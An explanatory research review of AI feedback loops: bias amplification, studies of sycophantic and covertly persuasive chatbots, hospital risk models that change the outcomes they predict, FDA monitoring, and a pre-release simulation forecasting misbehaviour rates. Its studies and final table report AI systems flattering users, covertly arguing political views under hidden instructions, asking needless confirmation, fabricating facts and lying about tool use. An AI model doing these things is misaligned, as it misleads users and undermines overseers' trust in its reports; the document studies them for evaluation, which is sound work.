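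### Why a model can amplify a small bias

A classifier trained to make as few errors as possible gives each case its most likely label. If x is a set of faces, it answers "more sad" whenever

$$P(\text{label is "more sad"} \mid x) > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Suppose that 40 of 100 sets are clearly sad, 40 are clearly happy and 20 are ambiguous. People judge the clear ones correctly but call 13 of the ambiguous ones sad, although only ten are. They therefore call 53 sets sad instead of 50, a bias of 3 points. If the model can't tell the ambiguous sets apart, it calls all 20 sad, because that matches people's labels 65% of the time. This brings its total to 60 and its bias to 10 points.

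Glickman and Sharot tested this explanation by changing how noisy the labels were while keeping their bias at 3 points. When the labels were otherwise accurate, the model's bias was also 3 points. When the labels were random, the faces gave the model no useful information, so it classified every set as sad, a bias of 50 points. When the labels were participants' real answers, which were correct 63% of the time, the model's bias was 15 points.

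A provider that finds a 3-point bias in its training labels therefore can't assume the model's bias will be as small. The same numbers won't apply to chatbots, which developers train differently, but chatbot users' ratings are also noisy.

### Accurate partners and biased pictures

The same kind of learning can improve people's judgement. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. They worked in turn with three simple programs: one that was always correct, one that overestimated by about 25 points on average, and one that made random errors. With the accurate program, the average error in people's own estimates fell from 15.03 points to 13.48. With the biased program, their average overestimate rose from 0.62 points to 2.66. In follow-up studies, groups of 50 each used a single program for longer, and both effects grew over time.

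Glickman and Sharot also tested a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed white men. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, before and after briefly seeing these pictures. White men's share of the choices rose from 32.36% to 38.20%. In a comparison group that saw abstract patterns instead, it went from 28.42% to 27.28%.

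These experiments show that people can learn a bias from an AI system, but the researchers leave the question of how long it lasts to future work.

### Weeks of conversation with a chatbot

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week experiment by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text or voice versions and to different kinds of conversation, and measured outcomes including loneliness and emotional dependence on the chatbot. In the revised analysis, the assigned conditions had no significant effects, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes.

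The second finding is a correlation because, although the study was randomised, nobody was assigned to heavier use. Heavy use may have made some people lonelier, or people who were becoming lonelier may have used the chatbot more.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

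People in the sycophantic group had a weaker preference than the neutral group for advice from friends and family over the chatbot, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. They were also less satisfied with their social interactions (5.51 against 5.70), although they spent as much time with other people. The chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations, so a conversation loop that carried context between sessions can't explain the results.

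The average effects are small, and the researchers chose topics on which flattery was likely to matter. They registered social satisfaction as an exploratory outcome, so that result is more tentative. Still, the changes appeared after only three weeks and were not concentrated among people with weak social ties.

A model's memory may itself affect users. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask language models for advice every day for five days. People whose model used past conversations or an intake survey sought advice and shared information differently from the comparison group.

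### How much does sycophantic advice distort judgement?

In the published version of their paper, Cheng and colleagues report three experiments with 2,405 people. Those who received sycophantic answers rated themselves 25 to 62% more "in the right" than those who received critical ones, and were 10 to 28% less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were smallest in the experiment where people discussed their own conflicts in a live chat.

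The size of these effects depends heavily on what the sycophantic model is compared with. In the live chat, Cheng and colleagues instructed the non-sycophantic model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". If Dana rated herself 4 out of 7 before the chat, then 5 after flattery and 4 after criticism would give the same one-point difference as 4 after flattery and 3 after criticism, but flattery would have changed her rating only in the first case.

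Ibrahim and colleagues used a neutral comparison for this reason. In a separate study of 1,099 people, they found that one sycophantic conversation did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The two teams measured different outcomes, so this doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues' results, but it suggests that criticism from the other model may explain part of the gap.

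Rathje, Ye and colleagues found that sycophantic chatbots made people's views on political topics more extreme and more certain (*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*). They ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four topics and four models.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains how even a careful reasoner could become overconfident. Suppose Dana thinks there is a 50% chance that her brother is selfish. If he is, every story about him will fit that description, and if he isn't, half of them will. A chatbot brings up three stories from her past messages, and all three fit. If she takes them for a random sample, her confidence should rise to

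$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5^3} \approx 0.89$$

But if the chatbot chose the stories because they fit her theory, she would have seen three fitting stories whether or not the theory was true, and her confidence should have stayed at 50%. The paper supports this argument with an experiment in which 557 people tried to discover a rule.

Not every study finds harm. Human Progress quotes the abstract of an experiment in which 1,500 people made decisions in 30 settings. On average, AI advice moved them away from their initial leanings, even though the model was measurably sycophantic. A sycophantic model can still mention something the user had overlooked.

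Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, also compared chatbots with different levels of sycophancy. They found no significant difference in how often people changed their opinions after talking to the chatbots, or in the quality of emails people revised with the chatbots' feedback. Each of the two studies divided about 200 people among four chatbots, so they could easily have missed a small effect. People did give lower ratings for respect and satisfaction to the chatbot instructed to put accuracy first. In a separate test, that chatbot kept to accurate answers under pressure 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the model without special instructions.

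### Eight weeks of covert argument

The experiments above mostly required people to discuss an assigned subject. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people choose their own subjects. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and other common features, and 3,160 people took part in the experiment after using it for four weeks.

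For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
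|---|---|---|
| Shift on a three-question scale, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| 95% confidence interval for the shift in support | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The main reason was that the chatbot had few opportunities. UBI came up in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the topic. The researchers had already added economic news and suggested topics to the app because they were reaching too few people.

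Velez and colleagues estimate that even people who encountered the argument shifted their views by only 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words in sentences that named UBI, compared with 212 in the open one. People whose chatbot argued for UBI had an average of three such covert conversations, and those whose chatbot argued against it had 1.8. That comes to very roughly 100 to 160 words over eight weeks, fewer than in one open conversation.

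### What may reconcile the results

Much of the disagreement comes from how often people were exposed to the system's influence. Glickman and Sharot's participants saw the model's answer 300 times in one task, and Ibrahim and colleagues' participants had 12 whole conversations about their own lives. The eight-week experiment lasted much longer, but most people in its covert group encountered the argument a few times or not at all.

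The task also matters. When people judge faces they have seen for only half a second, they have little to rely on, so an AI partner's answer is useful evidence. But they can judge a policy by their values and by what they have heard elsewhere. The researchers chose UBI partly because few people have firm opinions about it, so views on it were relatively easy to change.

The timing of the measurements also favoured open persuasion, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, whereas weeks could pass between a covert argument and the final survey. In a side experiment, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. The effect fell from 0.168 standard deviations to 0.101 within three weeks.

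The covert chatbot argued against its users, whereas a sycophantic one agrees with them, and this is the most important difference for feedback loops. A chatbot with a hidden political aim has to wait for a relevant subject to come up, but a user who wants reassurance about a quarrel will raise it themselves. The result of 1 percentage point is therefore good evidence that occasional covert counter-argument has a weak effect, but it provides little evidence about repeated agreement on a subject the user keeps raising.

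People may also be more likely to return to a chatbot that agrees with them. In Cheng and colleagues' live chat, people who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. By contrast, the covert chatbot's users were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. They sent about as many messages as the comparison group, but the researchers paid them for at least ten conversations a week, so the study could not show whether they would have stopped using it without the payment.

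### Do users notice?

In the dots experiment, the biased program influenced people as much as the accurate one did, but they believed the accurate one had influenced them more. Participants described Cheng and colleagues' sycophantic and critical models as objective or fair about equally often. The effects of sycophancy were stronger among those who considered the adviser objective. Telling people that the advice came from an AI did not weaken the effects.

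In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 novices used a more sycophantic and a less sycophantic chatbot for problem-solving tasks. Twelve noticed no difference, and participants rated the two about equally helpful and reliable. With so few people, the true share who would notice nothing could be from about 30 to 70%. Sycophancy may be harder to spot for someone who uses only one chatbot, since these participants had two to compare. Rathje and colleagues similarly concluded that people have a "preference for and blindness to sycophantic AI" (quoted in PsyPost).

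Some users notice when an AI is sycophantic. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied Reddit discussions from the second half of 2025. Users described testing for sycophancy by proposing deliberately bad business ideas, asking about their own work while pretending to be someone else, and comparing answers with other sources. These tests are sensible, but the discussions can't show how many users miss sycophancy, because people who post about it have already noticed it. Some users also wanted affirmation, particularly when they were isolated or dealing with trauma.

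Participants in Velez and colleagues' study also noticed something. The covert group rated the chatbot 0.13 points higher on a five-point scale for trying to persuade them, as if about one person in eight had moved up a point, but they trusted it no less. A provider that waits for users to report changes in their own judgement is therefore likely to miss most cases.

### Measuring the user as well as the chatbot

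To detect a user loop, a provider has to measure the same consenting people repeatedly. Glickman and Sharot's method of asking for a person's own judgement before the system answers is a good starting point. A provider could ask volunteers once a month how sure they are about a dilemma and what the other person in it might say, then let them discuss it with the chatbot.

Measuring people beforehand also reduces the number of participants needed. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, each of two equal groups needs about

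$$n \approx \frac{16(1-r^2)}{d^2}$$

people, where r is the correlation between the measurements before and after. An effect of 0.2, similar to those in the three-week study, requires about 400 people per group without a baseline measurement. An effect of 0.034 requires about 13,800, or about 2,600 if r is 0.9. A large provider could recruit that many volunteers, but a small one might have to pool its results with others.

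A provider could create a comparison group by randomly delaying an update for half of its volunteers and comparing the two halves before the second receives it. This would measure the effect of the update but not of chatbot use in general, since both groups would still be using a chatbot. Measuring the general effect would require people who agree to go without one, like Ibrahim and colleagues' fourth group. The study should also keep surveying people who stop using the chatbot, because they may be the ones it helped least.

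People who consent to a study may behave differently because they know they are being studied. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that their participants knew they might encounter persuasive information. Paying participants can also hide whether they would return by choice, so the provider should measure unpaid use separately. It should also record how often people encounter the behaviour in question, because it could otherwise mistake a strong influence that rarely reaches anyone for a weak one.

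Finally, the provider has to measure outcomes other than satisfaction with the chatbot. For Dana, these could include whether she has spoken to her brother, how certain she is that he was wrong, and whom she would ask for advice next time. The provider needs more than one such outcome. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, the sycophantic group spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, but their satisfaction with that time fell. A survey that measured only time would have missed this.

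## Hospital risk models that change the outcomes they predict

A hospital risk model uses a patient's records to estimate the chance of an event, such as a sudden deterioration, and alerts staff when the chance is high. Hospitals can compare these predictions with recorded outcomes, whereas chatbot providers seldom learn what people did with an answer. But the alerts can change the outcomes, because staff act on them. If staff treat a patient in time, the predicted event doesn't happen, and the alert looks like a false alarm in the records.

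### How a successful alert comes to look like a mistake

Suppose a model alerts staff whenever it estimates that a patient's risk of deteriorating is above 30%. In one year it flags 1,000 similar patients, of whom 400 would deteriorate without treatment. Staff treat all 1,000, and treatment prevents half of the deteriorations, so the hospital records 200.

The model's precision, the share of flagged patients who deteriorate, would have been 40% if nobody had acted on the alerts. The measured precision was 20% because acting on the alerts prevented 200 patients from deteriorating that year. The model was the same and the patients were just as ill, but a manager who looked only at precision would conclude that the model had become much worse.

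Suppose the hospital retrains the model every year on the previous year's records. After the first year, the retrained model estimates a 20% risk for patients like these, which is below the threshold, so the alerts stop. Without treatment, 400 of the next 1,000 deteriorate, and the next version estimates a 40% risk.

| Year | Model's estimate for these patients | Alerts | Deteriorations per 1,000 |
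|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | On | 200 |
| 2 | 20% | Off | 400 |
| 3 | 40% | On | 200 |
| 4 | 20% | Off | 400 |

The hospital averages 300 deteriorations a year, compared with 200 if it had kept the original model. Training on all past records instead of only the latest year's wouldn't solve the problem. The estimate would settle near 30%, and the alerts would be on about half the time.

Staff don't have to respond to every alert for this to happen. If they act on a share *a* of alerts and treatment prevents a share *e* of deteriorations, a true risk *r* appears in the records as

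$$r_{\text{recorded}} = r(1 - ae)$$

With r = 40%, a = 60% and e = 50%, the recorded risk is 28%, which is still low enough to switch the alerts off.

### When withheld care makes a prediction come true

Conversely, a harmful model can look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give fewer dying patients radiotherapy because of its side effects. The centre builds a model to predict who will survive for six months, and treats only those with good prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre is withholding it from the patients it would help most.

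The table illustrates this example with invented numbers for 100 patients in each group. AUC, a common measure of how well a model ranks patients, is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher predicted chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Who gets radiotherapy | Survivors with slow-growing tumours | Survivors with fast-growing tumours | AUC |
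|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 70 | 40 | 0.65 |
| Only patients with slow-growing tumours | 70 | 20 | 0.75 |

Twenty more people die, and the model's AUC rises by 0.10 because their deaths match its predictions. This can happen without retraining the model, so the EU AI Act's rule on feedback loops, which applies to systems that keep learning, wouldn't cover it.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues simulated many combinations of risk and treatment effect and found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1, in some cases even when treatment worked about equally well in both groups of patients. They also worked out what a change in AUC means in a simple setting where the hospital used to treat everyone alike and the model divides patients into two groups.

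| New policy | Policy before the model | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat nobody | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Treat patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat patients likely to have a good outcome | Treat nobody | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat patients likely to have a good outcome | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |

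The deterioration alerts belong in the first row of the table and the radiotherapy model in the last. Real hospitals rarely fit the table exactly, because doctors already treated some patients and not others before the model arrived. But the table still shows that nobody can interpret a rise or fall in AUC without knowing how the hospital treated patients before it used the model.

A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match the observed risks. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model in this setting is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, then it either changed no treatment decisions or changed only those where treatment makes no difference. If a model stays calibrated after release, that is therefore a sign that it is useless for choosing treatments.

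A loss of calibration can show whether patients are doing better or worse than before, if the mix of patients and the rest of their care have stayed the same. The original model's predictions then describe what would have happened under the old policy. In the first example, it predicts 400 deteriorations and 200 occur, so patients are doing better. In the second, it predicts that 40 patients with fast-growing tumours will survive and only 20 do, so they are doing worse. Retraining removes this evidence, which is a good reason to keep a frozen copy of the original model and continue to score patients with it.

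### Stable, accurate and good for patients

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction "performative" if it influences the outcome it is about. As a result, the data come from a distribution D(θ) that depends on the model in use. Retraining takes data produced under the current model, θₜ, and finds the model with the smallest average error on those data:

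$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

A model is performatively stable if this step returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, defined earlier as a model's error on the data it produces.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Suppose the chance of heads is 70%, plus 2 points for every 10 points by which the prediction exceeds 50%. A prediction of 70% raises the actual chance to 74%. Retraining moves the prediction to 74%, then 74.8%, and it eventually settles at 75%, where it matches the actual chance. But a prediction of 83.3% has a lower average squared error (0.183 against 0.188), even though the coin then lands heads only 76.7% of the time. The error is lower because the inflated prediction makes heads more likely, and outcomes that are closer to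 certain are easier to predict.

Retraining doesn't always converge on a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does under certain conditions, including that a small change in the model does not have a disproportionate effect on the data. An alert threshold violates this condition, because moving an estimate from 31% to 29% causes 200 more deteriorations per 1,000 patients. No estimate is stable in that example, because any estimate above 30% leads to a recorded risk of 20%, and any other estimate leads to 40%.

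The radiotherapy model, by contrast, becomes stable after one round of retraining. It predicts 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, the centre withholds treatment, and 20% survive. The model is also performatively optimal under squared error, even though more patients die under it. This is because the smallest possible average error for an event with probability p is p(1 − p), which is 0.16 when 20% survive and 0.24 when 40% do.

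Neither stability nor optimality in this sense measures patient outcomes. To find the best policy for patients, a hospital has to compare outcomes with and without treatment, which it can't do from prediction errors alone.

### Evidence from simulations and health records

*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* tested the first kind of loop in a simulation, using a published model that relies on electronic health records. Untreated patients whom the model flagged received an extra treatment with a chosen probability. If a patient who received it had suffered an adverse outcome, the simulation removed that outcome with a second chosen probability. As both probabilities approached 1, the AUC and a related measure based on precision dropped significantly, though the model's real ability to predict had not changed. The researchers warn that hospitals could needlessly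 update or abandon effective models.

This is a clean demonstration because the researchers knew which outcomes they had altered. It can't show how large the effect is in practice, which depends on how often staff respond to alerts and how well the treatment works.

This problem could arise with Scotland's SPARRA score, which predicts emergency hospital admissions. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* notes that family doctors could already see version 3 of the score, and might act on it, while researchers were developing version 4. Suppose a doctor sees a high score, adjusts a patient's medicines and prevents an admission. A new version trained on that patient's records would learn that such people are at low risk. If it then replaced the old score, similar patients might get no attention. This danger increases as the old score helps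 doctors prevent more admissions.

Retraining is often the right response to ordinary drift, which is easy to confuse with changes caused by the model itself. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* describes a model trained on emergency visits from 2016 and 2017, with its use simulated from 2018 to 2023. Its AUC averaged 0.875 without retraining, 0.893 with retraining every six months, and 0.892 with retraining every three months. Because this was a simulation, the predictions couldn't affect anyone's care and so couldn't distort the records used for retraining.

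The same simulation also shows the risk of relying on AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients but not how accurately it predicts the number who will need a bed. The model that nobody retrained had a higher AUC in the simulated years than in training (0.860), but its average daily error in predicting beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42.

### Estimating the risk without treatment

To find out whether a flagged patient was at risk, the hospital first has to record who received which treatment and when. These records may omit some responses to an alert, such as a nurse checking on the patient more often.

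It is tempting to measure the model only on flagged patients who went untreated, but they are usually the ones who looked least ill. Suppose that staff treat 700 of the 1,000 flagged patients:

| | Looked ill | Looked well | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Untreated | 50 | 250 | 300 |
| Untreated patients who deteriorated | 30 (60%) | 50 (20%) | 80 (27%) |

The untreated patients' overall rate of 27% is again below the alert threshold, though the true untreated risk of the whole group is 40%. The hospital can correct for this by calculating the untreated rate separately at each level of illness, L, and weighting it by the share of all flagged patients at that level. With Y = 1 for deterioration and T = 0 for no treatment, the estimate is

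$$\sum_{l} P(Y=1 \mid T=0, L=l)\,P(L=l) = 0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.40$$

This calculation assumes that the records capture every factor that affects both the decision to treat and the outcome. If nurses also act on hunches they don't write down, and those hunches are often right, the estimate will still be too low. Nobody can verify this assumption from the records alone.

The method also needs some untreated patients at every level of illness. With 50 untreated patients in the group that looked ill, the 95% margin of error on the 60% figure is about 14 percentage points. If staff treated everyone who looked ill, the hospital could not estimate the figure. The method therefore becomes less informative as the hospital gets better at responding to alerts. The analysis does not change anyone's care, so its main ethical risk is to privacy.

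Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend designing the model from the start to estimate each patient's outcome with and without treatment. Such a model would estimate the benefit of radiotherapy at 20 percentage points for fast-growing tumours and zero for slow-growing ones, and the cancer centre would see that its policy gave radiotherapy to the wrong group. Building such a model requires the same assumption about unrecorded reasons, or data from a trial.

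### Randomised and staggered alerts

Randomisation removes the need for that assumption. If the hospital hides the alerts for 100 randomly chosen patients out of the 1,000 flagged, and staff don't otherwise treat them, about 40 will deteriorate instead of 20. The hospital can then measure both the model's true precision and the benefit of the alerts, but hiding them will lead to about 20 avoidable deteriorations.

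Withholding alerts from randomly chosen patients is hard to justify once a hospital has good evidence that the alerts help. Before then, nobody knows whether they do more good than harm, since they can also lead to unnecessary treatment and distract staff from other patients. A compromise is to randomise only patients close to the alert threshold, for whom the right decision is least clear, but the result may not apply to the sickest patients.

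To test whether a model is safe to deploy, van Amsterdam and colleagues favour a cluster randomised trial, in which caregivers are randomly assigned to work with or without the model. Researchers then compare the average outcomes of all patients in the two groups. If researchers instead hid individual alerts, a doctor who had learned from one patient's alert might treat the next patient differently even without one.

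Patients of the same caregiver or ward tend to have similar outcomes, so a cluster trial needs more patients than a trial that randomizes them individually. With m patients in each cluster and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the required number is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For 50 patients per ward and a correlation of 0.02, it nearly doubles. The trial also depends on staff not carrying what they learn from one ward to another.

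A staggered rollout is easier to defend ethically. If a hospital can't install the model everywhere at once, it can draw lots for the order, and the wards still waiting serve as a comparison group. No patient has to wait longer because of the study, as long as the hospital doesn't slow the rollout to collect more data. But the comparison ends when the last ward receives the model. To evaluate later versions, the hospital could stagger each update the same way.

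### Tracking patients beside predictions

A hospital that can't randomise can still track deaths, transfers to intensive care and treatment rates for all patients, flagged or not, and break them down by group. In the deterioration example, falling precision together with more treatment and fewer deteriorations would suggest that the alerts work. In the radiotherapy example, a rising AUC together with less treatment and more deaths would be a reason to stop using the model.

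A before-and-after comparison is reliable only if nothing else changed. Deaths may fall because the hospital hired more nurses or a bad flu season ended, and van Amsterdam and colleagues warn about such concurrent policies and general trends. A comparison with similar hospitals that don't use the model would help, but the data are often in separate systems. For this reason, *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by Google researchers, treats monitoring health outcomes as a long-term ideal.

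Evidence on patient outcomes is scarce even for products already on sale. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) reports that, of 1,357 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), 34 had links to registered prospective trials, and researchers had evaluated only three on outcomes such as death or readmission.

Tracking detects harm only after patients have suffered it, so the hospital should decide in advance what results would lead it to suspend the model and who can order the suspension.

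### Planned model changes under FDA rules

The FDA regulates many of these models as medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs a new marketing submission to make a significant change, which is impractical for a model it intends to retrain. Under the FDA's nonbinding *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can include a plan for future changes when it first applies. The plan describes the changes and how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their risks and benefits. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

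In an appendix to the December 2024 version of the guidance, the FDA lists questions a manufacturer might answer, including what triggers retraining, how often the manufacturer will check safety and effectiveness, how it will notice changes in particular groups of patients, and whether it can return devices to an earlier version. None directly addresses whether treatment prompted by the device altered the outcomes used for retraining. A manufacturer could raise the issue under the questions about bias in new data or about the "reference standard", the method for deciding each patient's true condition.

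In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, an intensive care device sounds an alarm when a patient starts to become unstable, and the manufacturer wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. The new version's sensitivity, the share of unstable patients it detects, must stay within a set margin of the original's.

Suppose the manufacturer counts an alarm as false whenever the patient didn't deteriorate. With the numbers used earlier, 800 of 1,000 alarms would count as false, even though 200 of those patients avoided deterioration only because they were treated. The sensitivity requirement gives some protection, because a version that dropped all 1,000 alarms would also miss the 200 patients who deteriorated despite treatment.

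It does not protect patients for whom treatment always works. If 100 of the flagged patients have a condition that staff can reliably reverse, the records show none of them deteriorating. The new version could stop flagging such patients with no measured loss of sensitivity, and they would then go untreated. Clinicians could avoid this by judging each alarm from the signals recorded before treatment began, but only if those signals show clearly who was becoming unstable.

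### From a request for comment to a surveillance system

Monitoring after these changes is less settled. In 2025, the FDA's *Request For Public Comment* sought advice, due by 1 December, on measuring how AI devices perform in real use. The FDA acknowledged that many evaluations rely mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions. It asked which metrics and data sources people use, what should trigger closer review, and how best to use clinical outcomes and user feedback to update models.

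The agency listed changes in clinical practice, patients, data and users' behaviour among the causes of declining performance. It didn't mention that a device can change the outcomes used to judge it, although respondents could raise this under a question about how clinicians' use affects performance over time. The request is explicitly not guidance and proposes no policy change.

In its reply, the American Hospital Association, which has nearly 5,000 member hospitals and other health organisations, asked the FDA to concentrate on higher-risk devices (American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025)). It also pointed out that rural hospitals and those serving poorer patients may lack the resources for monitoring, as the trade magazine 24x7 reported. Methods for dealing with the outcome loop are among the most demanding. A small hospital with 50 flagged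 patients a year could not estimate untreated risk precisely alone and would have to pool its data with others.

A shared system may be on the way. ECRI (2026), a patient-safety nonprofit, announced on 3 December that the FDA had awarded it a contract to monitor the real-world performance of AI devices. Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, said in November that ECRI was looking for hospitals to help develop the framework, but gave no timetable or contract value, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI has also extended its network for reporting device problems to cover AI, and has begun to receive reports.

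Participating hospitals will form an advisory group, with recruitment open until March 2027, and ECRI will analyse 12 months of data for public dashboards and independent reports (Yesil, 2026, *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*). In October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA separately plans to finalise its broader guidance on AI devices and draft advice on generative AI over the coming year.

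The data that hospitals send will determine whether ECRI's system can detect an outcome loop. If they send only predictions and outcomes, a dashboard would show the deterioration model's precision falling from 40% to 20%, and readers might conclude that a successful device was failing. If they also send each patient's treatments and the date each ward began using the device, analysts could compare wards that had the device with wards that did not yet have it.

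## Turning evidence from use into tests before release

ECRI's dashboards will describe devices that hospitals already use. To protect future patients or users, somebody also has to turn such evidence into a test for the next version, a process known as the evaluation loop.

Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, make the general case for turning evidence from use into tests before release. They argue that fixed benchmarks often have doubtful validity and that case-by-case investigations rarely scale. They draw three lessons from aerospace, transport and pharmaceuticals: metrics must apply to real-world performance, researchers must keep refining them, and the field needs institutions and norms for evaluation. NIST's 2026 report repeats their proposal to compare results from before and after release.

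A provider completes the loop by recording what its tests predict, measuring the same thing in use, explaining the difference and revising the test. Explaining the difference takes the most work. The housing office's tests predicted 2% wrong answers, but its reviewers found 7% in live chats. If the same reviewers re-mark the old test answers and find 4% wrong, stricter marking explains 2 points of the 5-point difference. If the office then runs live questions through its test setup and gets 6% wrong, the questions explain another 2 points. The last point must come from the live service, perhaps from an outdated database. The office would then know it needs a marking guide, newer test questions and a test setup closer to the live service.

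### Replaying conversations with a new model

OpenAI has built a version of this loop from its users' conversations. Three of its researchers described early work in December 2025. In June 2026 Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, presented a fuller method and tested its forecasts. (Williams and Carroll, who worked on both, had earlier led the experiment that trained models on simulated ratings.)

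To test a candidate model, the researchers:

1. pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest
2. have the candidate write the next answer
3. run an automated audit that searches the new answers for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour
4. have another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grade every answer for each known kind, and use the resulting rates as forecasts
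5. apply the same graders to real answers after release and compare.

If the sample included Dana's quarrel, the recording might stop after she objects that her brother always does this. The candidate would then reply in place of the old model.

The graders covered 20 categories. Eleven were types of forbidden or harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging emotional reliance, and nine were forms of misalignment, such as inventing search results. No category covered sycophancy in general, so these graders would probably have missed GPT-4o's flattery, though OpenAI could add a grader for it.

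To protect privacy, the researchers used only ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Software first removed account identifiers and identifiable information, and the paper reports only totals. The researchers also excluded temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files, which left about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The forecast therefore doesn't cover, for example, a temporary chat that someone opens to discuss an embarrassing problem. The comparison after release won't show this gap, because it excludes the same kinds of chat.

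### How well the forecasts held up

The main test, of GPT-5.4, used about 700,000 conversations from March 2026. The table gives some results per 100,000 answers. "Calculator hacking" means that the model used the browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
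| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was impressive, since anyone who expected GPT-5.4 to behave like GPT-5.2 would have missed a threefold rise. But the forecasts for the last three rows were wrong about the direction of change, and the one for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21.

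Over all 20 categories, the forecasts were no more accurate on average than assuming that nothing would change (p = 0.66). OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), omits this result and focuses on categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where the simulation was more accurate than the no-change assumption in 8 of 11 cases. That comparison is a little unfair, because assuming no change is bound to do badly where rates changed a lot, and nobody knows before release which categories those will be.

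A provider needs to know how far to trust a forecast of a large change. In the published figures, the forecast differed from GPT-5.2's live rate by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories, and the live rate then moved in the predicted direction in five of them.

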